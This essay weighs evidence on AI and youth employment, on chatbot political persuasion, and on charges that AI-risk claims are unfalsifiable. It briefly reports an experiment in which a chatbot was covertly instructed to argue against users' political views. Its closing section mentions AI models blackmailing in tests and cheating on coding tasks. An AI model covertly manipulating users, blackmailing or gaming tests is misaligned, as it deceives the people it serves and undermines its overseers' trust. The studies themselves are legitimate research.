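
Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose about 10 percent. This comparison by age is the study's main safeguard against other explanations, because a general collapse in demand for accounting, for example, should also hurt accountants in their forties.

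The study does not support claims of mass unemployment. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. Fewer young workers left their jobs than before, in both exposed and unexposed occupations.

### From 13 percent to 19 percent

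News reports have quoted three different figures from the study, and they do not all measure the same thing. The abstract of the first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, gave a relative decline of 13 percent, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16 percent in November. Both figures came from a regression that adjusts for each firm's overall hiring. In simplified form, for workers in one age group:

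log(expected employment) = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t)

Here f is the firm, q the exposure group and t the month. The α term allows for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The β term accounts for anything that changes employment equally across the firm in a given month, such as a loss of customers. The γ term is the remaining change in each exposure group, compared with the least exposed group at the same firms.

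The 19 percent comes from comparing growth rates without this adjustment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the same figure for July 2025, so the two measures can be compared.

| Data up to | Fall within firms, most exposed fifth against least | Simple gap, two most exposed fifths against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Not reported |
| June 2026 | 5–7%, depending on which firms are included | 19% |

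The simple gap has grown by four percentage points, while the within-firm estimate has roughly halved. The appendix gives the original estimate as a fall of 11.7 log points (about 11 percent), slightly below the 13 percent in the first abstract. By June 2026, the first version's firm-size rules gave a fall of 5.3 log points (about 5 percent), with a p-value of 0.26. That p-value implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of 4 percent, so the earlier estimate could still be right, but it is much less certain than it seemed.

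The researchers attribute the change mainly to better data. They had improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With looser rules about which firms to include, the fall is about 7 percent and statistically significant. The second most exposed group shows a larger fall, of 11 to 12 percent, under either set of rules. This is a slight problem for an explanation based on AI, since the most exposed group should then have the biggest loss, although the difference could be due to chance.

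Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple gap because it requires no modelling choices, but it still requires some, such as where to divide the exposure groups and which month to start from. Changing the main measure just as the old one showed a weaker result also makes a finding look steadier than it is. However, they reported both measures and explained the change, so readers can compare them.

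### The interest-rate account

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that AI came too late to explain the decline. Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, and Iscenko works on his team. Google sells AI and has an interest in whether the public blames AI for lost jobs, which is a reason to check their argument closely but not to dismiss it.

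Iscenko and Curto Millet used a database of 238 million American job advertisements. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The decline began before ChatGPT existed, but the US Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

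A hiring slowdown that treats all ages alike can still reduce employment only among the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate this with an imaginary occupation that employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65. Suppose it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group aged 22 to 25 now contains three ages instead of four, so it has shrunk by 25 percent. The group aged 26 to 30 loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays the same size.

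The same arithmetic applies to a partial cut. If hiring falls by a share s and stays there, the young group shrinks to 1 − s × t/4 of its original size after t years, for up to four years. By then, the occupation has hired everyone in the group at the lower rate, so the group stops shrinking. Suppose hiring in exposed occupations fell by 22 percent relative to other occupations in April 2022 and never recovered. Measured from November 2022, the young group would be 15 percent short by July 2025 and 19 percent short by June 2026, the same figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for the simple gap.

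The match does not show that this happened, because the 22 percent was chosen to produce it. Young people also change jobs often, so the adjustment would finish in less than four years. But the calculation shows that a gap widening for years is not, by itself, evidence that its cause is getting stronger.

### What the two accounts predict

Since both accounts explain why young people in exposed occupations lost ground, that fact can't decide between them. They differ on other points.

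| | If AI is the main cause | If the interest-rate rises are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Little change until firms could use AI at work | Hiring falls from spring 2022 |
| Age | Firms cut junior hiring more than senior hiring | Firms cut hiring at all ages, and ageing does the rest |
| Occupation | Largest falls where AI completes tasks by itself | Largest falls where jobs depend most on borrowing costs |
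| After rates fall | The gap grows as AI improves and spreads | Hiring recovers, and the gap stops growing and later closes |

Interest rates explain the timing of the first year's decline better than AI does. Nearly half of the decline among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. In late 2023, fewer than one in ten large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

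The Stanford economists accepted much of this. In February 2026 they replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they adjust for each firm's hiring. They attributed the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. This concession gave up the coincidence with ChatGPT's release, but it made their claim more plausible, since AI tools were better and more widely used by 2024. However, the 19 percent gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes the earlier decline that they no longer attribute mainly to AI.

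The evidence conflicts on whether hiring fell more for young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that junior ones stabilised sooner. In the ADP records, however, young people's share of new hires fell further in more exposed occupations. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share was 0.5 percentage points lower in 2022 than in 2019, and 1.1 points lower in 2025. An equal percentage cut in hiring at every age would have left the share unchanged. The payroll evidence seems stronger because it counts people whom firms hired, while the advertising database infers seniority from job titles and descriptions. But the share was also 0.4 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, so movements of that size can happen without generative AI.

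Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that young workers usually suffer most in a downturn because firms stop hiring beginners. That may be true, but it would explain a fall in the junior share of hires, whereas their ageing argument applies even if that share stays the same. If they use whichever argument fits the data, no finding about the age of new hires could count against their view.

Both sides cite a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues on which workers suffer when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that rate rises hit easily automated jobs hardest. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the paper's data and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for rate sensitivity only changed the relative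 decline in the most exposed fifth from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This is some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but Zens's data come from before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work.

The AI account passed a more specific test. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to complete tasks for them or to work on tasks with them. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in use of Claude to complete tasks, but did not fall significantly with collaborative use. The link with completing tasks weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Neither high interest rates nor ageing would obviously produce this pattern. The result also held in Anthropic's later data. The test is weaker because Anthropic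 collected all these data after the decline had begun, and only from users of its own product.

Interest rates peaked in 2023 and began to fall in 2024, but the gap did not close. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘It’s not going away’* that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4 percent a year after that. This counts against an account in which hiring recovers soon after rates fall. Yet rates have stayed well above their 2021 level, and if hiring depends on that level, the ageing arithmetic allows the gap to grow until about the spring of 2026. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 brief from another Stanford institute, postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year, which points to a recovery. Iscenko and Curto Millet did not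 say how soon hiring should recover, so it is hard to tell whether their account has failed this test.

### Doubts that remain if interest rates are not the cause

Refuting the interest-rate explanation would not show that AI is responsible, because there are other possible causes. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues name disrupted schooling during the pandemic and the spread of remote work as plausible ones. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

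Education is the most troublesome alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the relative decline, from 18 to 9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the adjusted figure runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of 1. The researchers argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The video-game researchers faced the same problem when they adjusted for an aggressive temperament. One way to make progress is to compare occupations that employ similar proportions of graduates. Among occupations where few workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, as the AI account predicts. Exposure made much less difference in occupations where most workers have degrees.

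Whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring depends on the data. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for most of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied almost the same method to the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted the decline after they adjusted for remote work, while remote work no longer predicted it after they adjusted for AI exposure. Since the methods were so similar, at least one data set must represent the whole economy poorly.

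The researchers also withdrew their November 2025 claim that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models came into wide use. With records going back to 2018, they found that exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. They argue that the end of a pandemic boom doesn't explain this further fall.

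The gap may also be much smaller in the country as a whole than among ADP's clients, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the relative fall was 2 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but the 19 percent should not be read as an estimate for all young Americans.

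Outsiders cannot rerun the full analysis because the payroll records are confidential. ADP is also a corporate member of the Stanford lab that produced the study, but it is allowed to review the paper only to protect confidential information. The lab publishes results by occupation every month, so critics can at least check whether the pattern lasts.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer young people?

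If AI is the cause, young workers' employment should fall most at the firms that use it. The ADP data can't test this prediction directly, because exposure scores don't show which firms use AI and ADP removes the firms' identities. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested it in Denmark by linking surveys about AI use to official records of jobs and pay. In the 2025 version of their study, they found practically no effect on workers' earnings or hours. In the 2026 version, according to the summary in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), they found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations as in the United States, but the decline was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI.

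This is the strongest evidence against the AI account, because the decline appeared in the occupations and age group that the account predicts, but not especially at the firms it predicts. It is not decisive, because employees may use AI without their employer's encouragement, and a firm that has not adopted AI may delay hiring because it expects to adopt it. Danish and American employers also work under different rules. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

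Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so neither study amounts to an experiment. A firm cutting costs may buy AI and stop hiring for the same reason, while a growing firm may have more money to spend on both AI and staff. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years, but those firms may have been growing already.

### Anthropic's attempt to fix its measures early

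In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) tried to decide, before large job losses appeared, how to look for them. Both work for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. A finding of large losses would have supported his prediction, but Massenkoff and McCrory found little effect so far.

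Massenkoff and McCrory started from Eloundou's exposure scores but counted a task only if people were using Claude for it at work, and gave more weight to tasks that Claude completed by itself. By this measure, programmers were the most exposed, with 75 percent of their work covered. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no exposure. Their main outcome was unemployment, which they compared between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure, using the Current Population Survey.

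They also said they could detect unemployment rising about one percentage point more among exposed workers than among unexposed workers. A doubling from 3 to 6 percent, like the one in the 2007–2009 recession, should therefore be visible. If unemployment rose equally in both groups, they would not attribute it to AI. These commitments make their approach easier to test than most claims in this debate. As of March 2026, they had found no systematic rise.

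That result hardly counts against the Stanford finding, however. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 made up only about 6 percent of employment in the two most exposed groups. Even if all the young workers missing from these jobs were unemployed, unemployment in the exposed groups would rise by little more than one percentage point, about the smallest change that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. Many of them would not be counted in those groups, because the survey does not assign an occupation to people who have never had a job.

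Anthropic therefore also looked at hiring. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds began jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with a visible divergence from 2024. Older workers showed no such fall. The result was only just statistically significant, and TechInformed reported that Anthropic soon had to correct the chart because the two groups' labels were reversed. Still, a different data set showed a decline in the same age group, starting in the year the Stanford economists had named a month earlier. A prediction made in advance, as Lakatos asked for, would have been better evidence.

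Anthropic plans to update its exposure measure as people use Claude for more tasks. That is sensible, but it will change which workers count as exposed. If an occupation counts as exposed only after AI has replaced people in it, exposure will seem to predict job losses that have already happened. Also reporting every future result using the March 2026 scores would prevent this.

### Did either side say what would change its mind?

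Iscenko and Curto Millet list five things to monitor, including wages, job postings and the tasks that beginners do. They do not say what result on any of the five would persuade them that AI was reducing entry-level jobs. They would in principle expect AI to affect wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay. But Iscenko and Curto Millet add that various circumstances can hide such an effect.

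The Stanford economists named no such result either. They now present their findings as descriptions, and in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August revision, they say they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. This is honest, but it means no future figure would contradict them about the cause. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, since it likens young workers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Brynjolfsson told Fortune about the decline in young people's jobs, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He has made a dated public bet with the economist Robert Gordon, but it is about whether productivity will rise.

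Both sides could accept a test based on the ageing arithmetic, which would use the monthly payroll figures and need no experiment. If a single lasting cut in hiring in 2022 caused the gap, the gap should stop growing at about 19 percent, and the shortage should move into the group aged 26 to 30. If AI is the main cause and continues to spread, the gap should keep growing. Google's economists could agree that a gap above 25 percent by mid-2028 would count against their account. The Stanford economists could agree that a gap still at 19 percent or lower, despite much greater use of AI in the exposed occupations, would count against AI as the main cause.

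## Experiments on chatbots and political views

The claim that AI will sway voters, like the claim that social media harms some children, is almost impossible to refute until someone says whose opinions will move, how far, by what means and for how long. A chatbot that shifts its users' opinions by one point for a week would count as swaying voters, and so would a campaign that shifts a whole electorate by five points until polling day, but only the campaign is likely to change who governs.

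### What forecasters said before the 2024 elections

In late 2023 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in the coming US presidential election (Fortune, 2023). He added, "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong." This was candid, but he didn't say what result would prove him wrong. His examples were things that voters "could see", such as a fake video of President Biden being rushed to hospital, so an election without such a video wouldn't contradict him.

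According to The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign on the ethics of technology, said in 2023 that 2024 would be "the last human election" and that whoever had more computing power would win from then on. The second prediction would be testable if they said how to measure a campaign's computing power and accepted that a win by the side with less of it would refute the prediction.

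The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reported that 39 were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which crude fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. Tech Brew (2024) likewise found little clear evidence that AI fakes had made a difference, though some experts warned that the full story was not yet known.

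These findings contradict the "tsunami" claim on any ordinary reading of the word. They are weaker evidence about votes, because a list of fakes that journalists noticed leaves out any that fooled everyone, and counting fakes doesn't measure anybody's opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse, which is about as vague as predicting one. But their reason, that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, could have turned out wrong.

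Political scientists have a way to make this kind of reasoning measurable. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separated persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

average shift among all voters = share who receive the message × average shift among those who receive it

If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but reaches only 2 percent of voters, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. Two large experiments in 2026 produced very different results mainly because one measured only how many people the chatbot reached, while the other also measured how far it moved them.

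### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with human experts, with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

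The researchers gave the human experts a good chance to do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals that everyone would argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. If AI had been no better than skilled humans, this design would probably have shown it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points (95 percent interval) | AI's lead over them (95 percent interval) |
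|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

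Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it produced more text. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When they held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This was a risky test of their explanation, because AI might have kept its lead by choosing better arguments. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of factual claims, so the result does not establish their view that the number of claims is what matters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

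The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The canvassers had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face.

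Whether a chatbot is instructed to persuade probably matters too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes*, Cheung (2026) found that donations did not differ between people who discussed the decision with an AI adviser, another person or nobody, although participants rated the AI advisers as more convincing than the human ones.

Most of the effect on attitudes disappeared within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this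 follow-up, but the fall is far too large for flexible analysis to explain.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

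For 1,422 participants, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because conversations about jobs and money give the chatbot chances to mention it.

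| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments (95 percent interval) | One open conversation (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The comparison group for the covert arguments was everyone who had used the unmodified chatbot, before the final conversation. For the open conversation, it was the control group that had chatted about autumn.

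Velez and colleagues preregistered their analysis the day after the covert arguments began and before collecting any outcome data. They had predicted the direction of the covert effect, and the prediction passed a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025. But they report no smallest effect of interest, so readers can dispute whether the effect is "little". They also added the conversion into percentage points later. The converted interval excludes anything close to 21 points but includes shifts that could decide a close election, and the researchers accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in one.

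The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page for all groups, which raised the figure to 60 percent. This departed from the plan, but it gave covert persuasion a better chance of working, so it does not undermine the finding that the effect was small.

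In a second, more damaging departure, the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first covert effect was so small. They therefore could not test whether the effect of the open conversation would last. If it faded as AI's effect did in Hackenburg's follow-up, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 within ten months. That would be close to the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks, although the covert effect would presumably fade too.

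The result could also have been small because the chatbot was bad at persuading. Velez and colleagues had run a separate experiment to check the auxiliary assumption that it could persuade people. A single conversation moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the two models they used and by 0.82 with the other.

The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, with an upper limit of 0.14. Both figures are far below 0.36, so the rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the difference either. The most likely remaining explanation is that a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with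 212 in the open one.

After even these short remarks, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company trying this would lose customers. So far, the only evidence for this is what people said. The covert group did not send significantly fewer messages during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to take part.

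### Which warnings the two studies bear on

The studies are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once someone is in a persuasive conversation, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often ordinary use leads to one. The open conversation in the second study also had a large effect, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the covert result. The broad warning contains at least four claims, and the evidence for them differs.

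| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuades better than human experts in text | Experts do as well under fair conditions | Supported |
| One conversation with AI changes views lastingly | Little of the effect remains months later | Mostly contradicted: about a seventh remained |
| A company can greatly shift users' views with a hidden instruction | Only a small shift after weeks of use | Contradicted for one issue and a restrained instruction |
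| AI persuasion changes who wins elections | Votes do not move where campaigns use it | Untested |

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. They also say effects could be larger if a company argued more forcefully or trained a model specifically to persuade, or if people didn't know, as the participants did, that they might encounter persuasive material. Anyone who thinks a specially trained model would covertly succeed could predict that it would move opinion by more than 0.07 standard deviations in the same design.

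METR asked outsiders to forecast its results, but neither team reports doing so. The nearest thing is a public prediction from May 2026 in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, where Brendan Nyhan, Yamil Velez and two colleagues expected that using AI to change public opinion durably at scale would be difficult. The covert experiment fits this prediction, but they put no number on "difficult", and Velez was testing an expectation he already held.

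Critics had also questioned how far the earlier persuasion experiments applied outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he found no evidence of them. Looking for visible effects is a fair test of dramatic claims but a poor test of modest ones, because nobody could separate a one-point shift from everything else that affects an election.

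### From stated opinions to votes

Neither study measured votes. Hackenburg and colleagues list vote choice among the higher-stakes outcomes they did not test, and the 21 points in the other study come from treating a survey answer as a vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal. That figure also overstates what a campaign could gain. The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so nearly everyone could shift toward its position. A campaign for basic income would gain mainly from the 40 percent or so who did not already support it. If every voter had the conversation and support in that group rose by 21 points, total support would rise by about 8 points.

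Few voters seem likely to start a conversation about politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ever raise the subject must be higher, since each person has many conversations.

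Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had people chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of the candidates. In the results, published in 2025, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a bot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. But the bots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, and the effects had weakened a month later, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

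The effect on an election also depends on what the chatbot replaces. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Simon cites an estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. If campaigns replaced traditional methods with AI, they would persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many on the same budget. This prediction is definite enough that a campaign's own records could show it to be false.

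Ballots are secret, but American officials publish results by precinct, so a trial could use real votes. Suppose a campaign offered openly labelled chatbot conversations about a ballot measure in 200 randomly chosen precincts and not in 200 others. If the precincts' results, adjusted for past elections, had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 0.3 points. People who expect AI to swing elections could agree beforehand that a gain of less than 1 point for the campaign's side would count against their view. If the chatbot had no effect, the trial would rule out a 1-point gain about 19 times in 20. The trial would measure the combined result of how many people used the chatbot, how much it persuaded them, how much of that effect faded before polling day, and any influence they had on their neighbours. It would not test covert persuasion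 by an AI company, which researchers could not ethically try in a real election.

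## Whether critics ask of these studies what they ask of other claims

Critics seldom call a study of technology's effects unfalsifiable. They have complained instead that the MIT essay study had too few participants, that the Meta experiments could not measure effects on a whole society, and that interest rates, rather than AI, explained the payroll study's results. Those who do call claims unfalsifiable are mostly objecting to broad forecasts about AI. Many of these critics also make forecasts, so readers can check whether they hold their own to the same standard.

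### Who calls these claims unfalsifiable

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Marc Andreessen challenged warnings about AI in nearly Popper's terms. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described the essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that people who gave the warnings mostly replied that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. That would be a poor answer, because nobody can prove that about any open-ended claim. But the essay's title is also a forecast, and his two questions apply to it as well.

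Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run an AI company and were answering a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems trained by present methods will develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues asked what the theory predicts about systems that come before a superintelligent machine, and said that if it predicts nothing about them it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that demanding evidence from the superintelligent machine itself would be unreasonable. Asking for predictions about earlier systems is sensible, since the decisive observation would come too late to help anyone.

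Barnett and colleagues weaken their charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable by also arguing that the evidence contradicts it. They say the theory would most naturally lead one to expect AI systems to plot against people, and that users rarely catch one doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence counts against it. Both charges can hold only if Yudkowsky and Soares started with a testable theory and then reinterpreted it, which Barnett and colleagues suspect. The critic then has to compare what the proponents wrote at different dates, as with Popper's criticism of Freud.

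The critics' own theory has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are "distinctly human". People have done most of the bad things a chatbot can do with words, so it is hard to think of ordinary misconduct that would not fit that description. Models behave more strangely when given bizarre inputs designed to confuse them, but Barnett and colleagues set those cases aside because future systems may not face such inputs. Before the next generation of models comes out, each side could name a behaviour it would not expect to see.

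Sceptics of AI also make the charge of unfalsifiability. *Russell's Teapot*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses technology executives of "a deluge of unfalsifiable predictions" about mass unemployment and boundless riches. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to detect. Russell argued that whoever claims it exists has to supply the evidence. Yet some of the predictions in the article can be tested. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, reportedly said that AI agents can replace every white-collar job in 18 months, which can be checked once that time has passed. The article's better complaint is that executives face no consequences when a deadline passes, because they can name a new one.

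INET then makes its own forecasts, including that AI will not destroy most white-collar jobs and that its net effect on productivity "will likely be small". On productivity, the article cites economists who expected about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth in 2030, but it doesn't state how much extra growth would refute the forecast.

The economist Noah Smith came closest to making the charge against a single study. In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, he predicted that people would always find some group of struggling workers and blame AI, and asked, "who will be able to prove them wrong?" He suspected the first version of the payroll study of "specification search", in which researchers look through many groups until one fits. He had some grounds for this, since two researchers had just compared unemployment using five measures of AI exposure. They found no detectable difference on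 three measures, and a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points on the other two.

Smith asked for a reason, given in advance, why AI should hurt young workers and spare middle-aged ones. The economist Joshua Gans soon offered the explanation that AI can replace formal education but makes experience more valuable. Since Gans already knew the result, his explanation needs to pass a new test. It implies, for instance, that older workers should also be hurt in occupations exposed to AI where experience matters little.

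### A column that found AI moderating

In the spring of 2026 critics attacked a claim that favoured AI. John Burn-Murdoch reported in a Financial Times column of 28 March, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, that all the main chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions". His opening argument, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), was that radio and television strengthened experts and elites, whereas the printing press and TikTok weakened them. He expected chatbots to have the same effect as radio and television.

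No people took part in the chatbot test. According to the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, who criticised the column in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, gave half of them political beliefs taken from survey data, and let them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's new position:

new position = 0.8 × starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

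Suppose 50 is the political centre on a scale from 0 to 100. A user who starts at 90 and gets an answer of 45 ends at 81. If the chatbot had agreed with the user by answering 90, the user would have stayed at 90, and an answer of 100 would have moved the user to 92. The test could therefore have contradicted the claim that chatbots give moderate answers to people with extreme views, but not the claim that people move towards those answers, because the formula assumes that they do.

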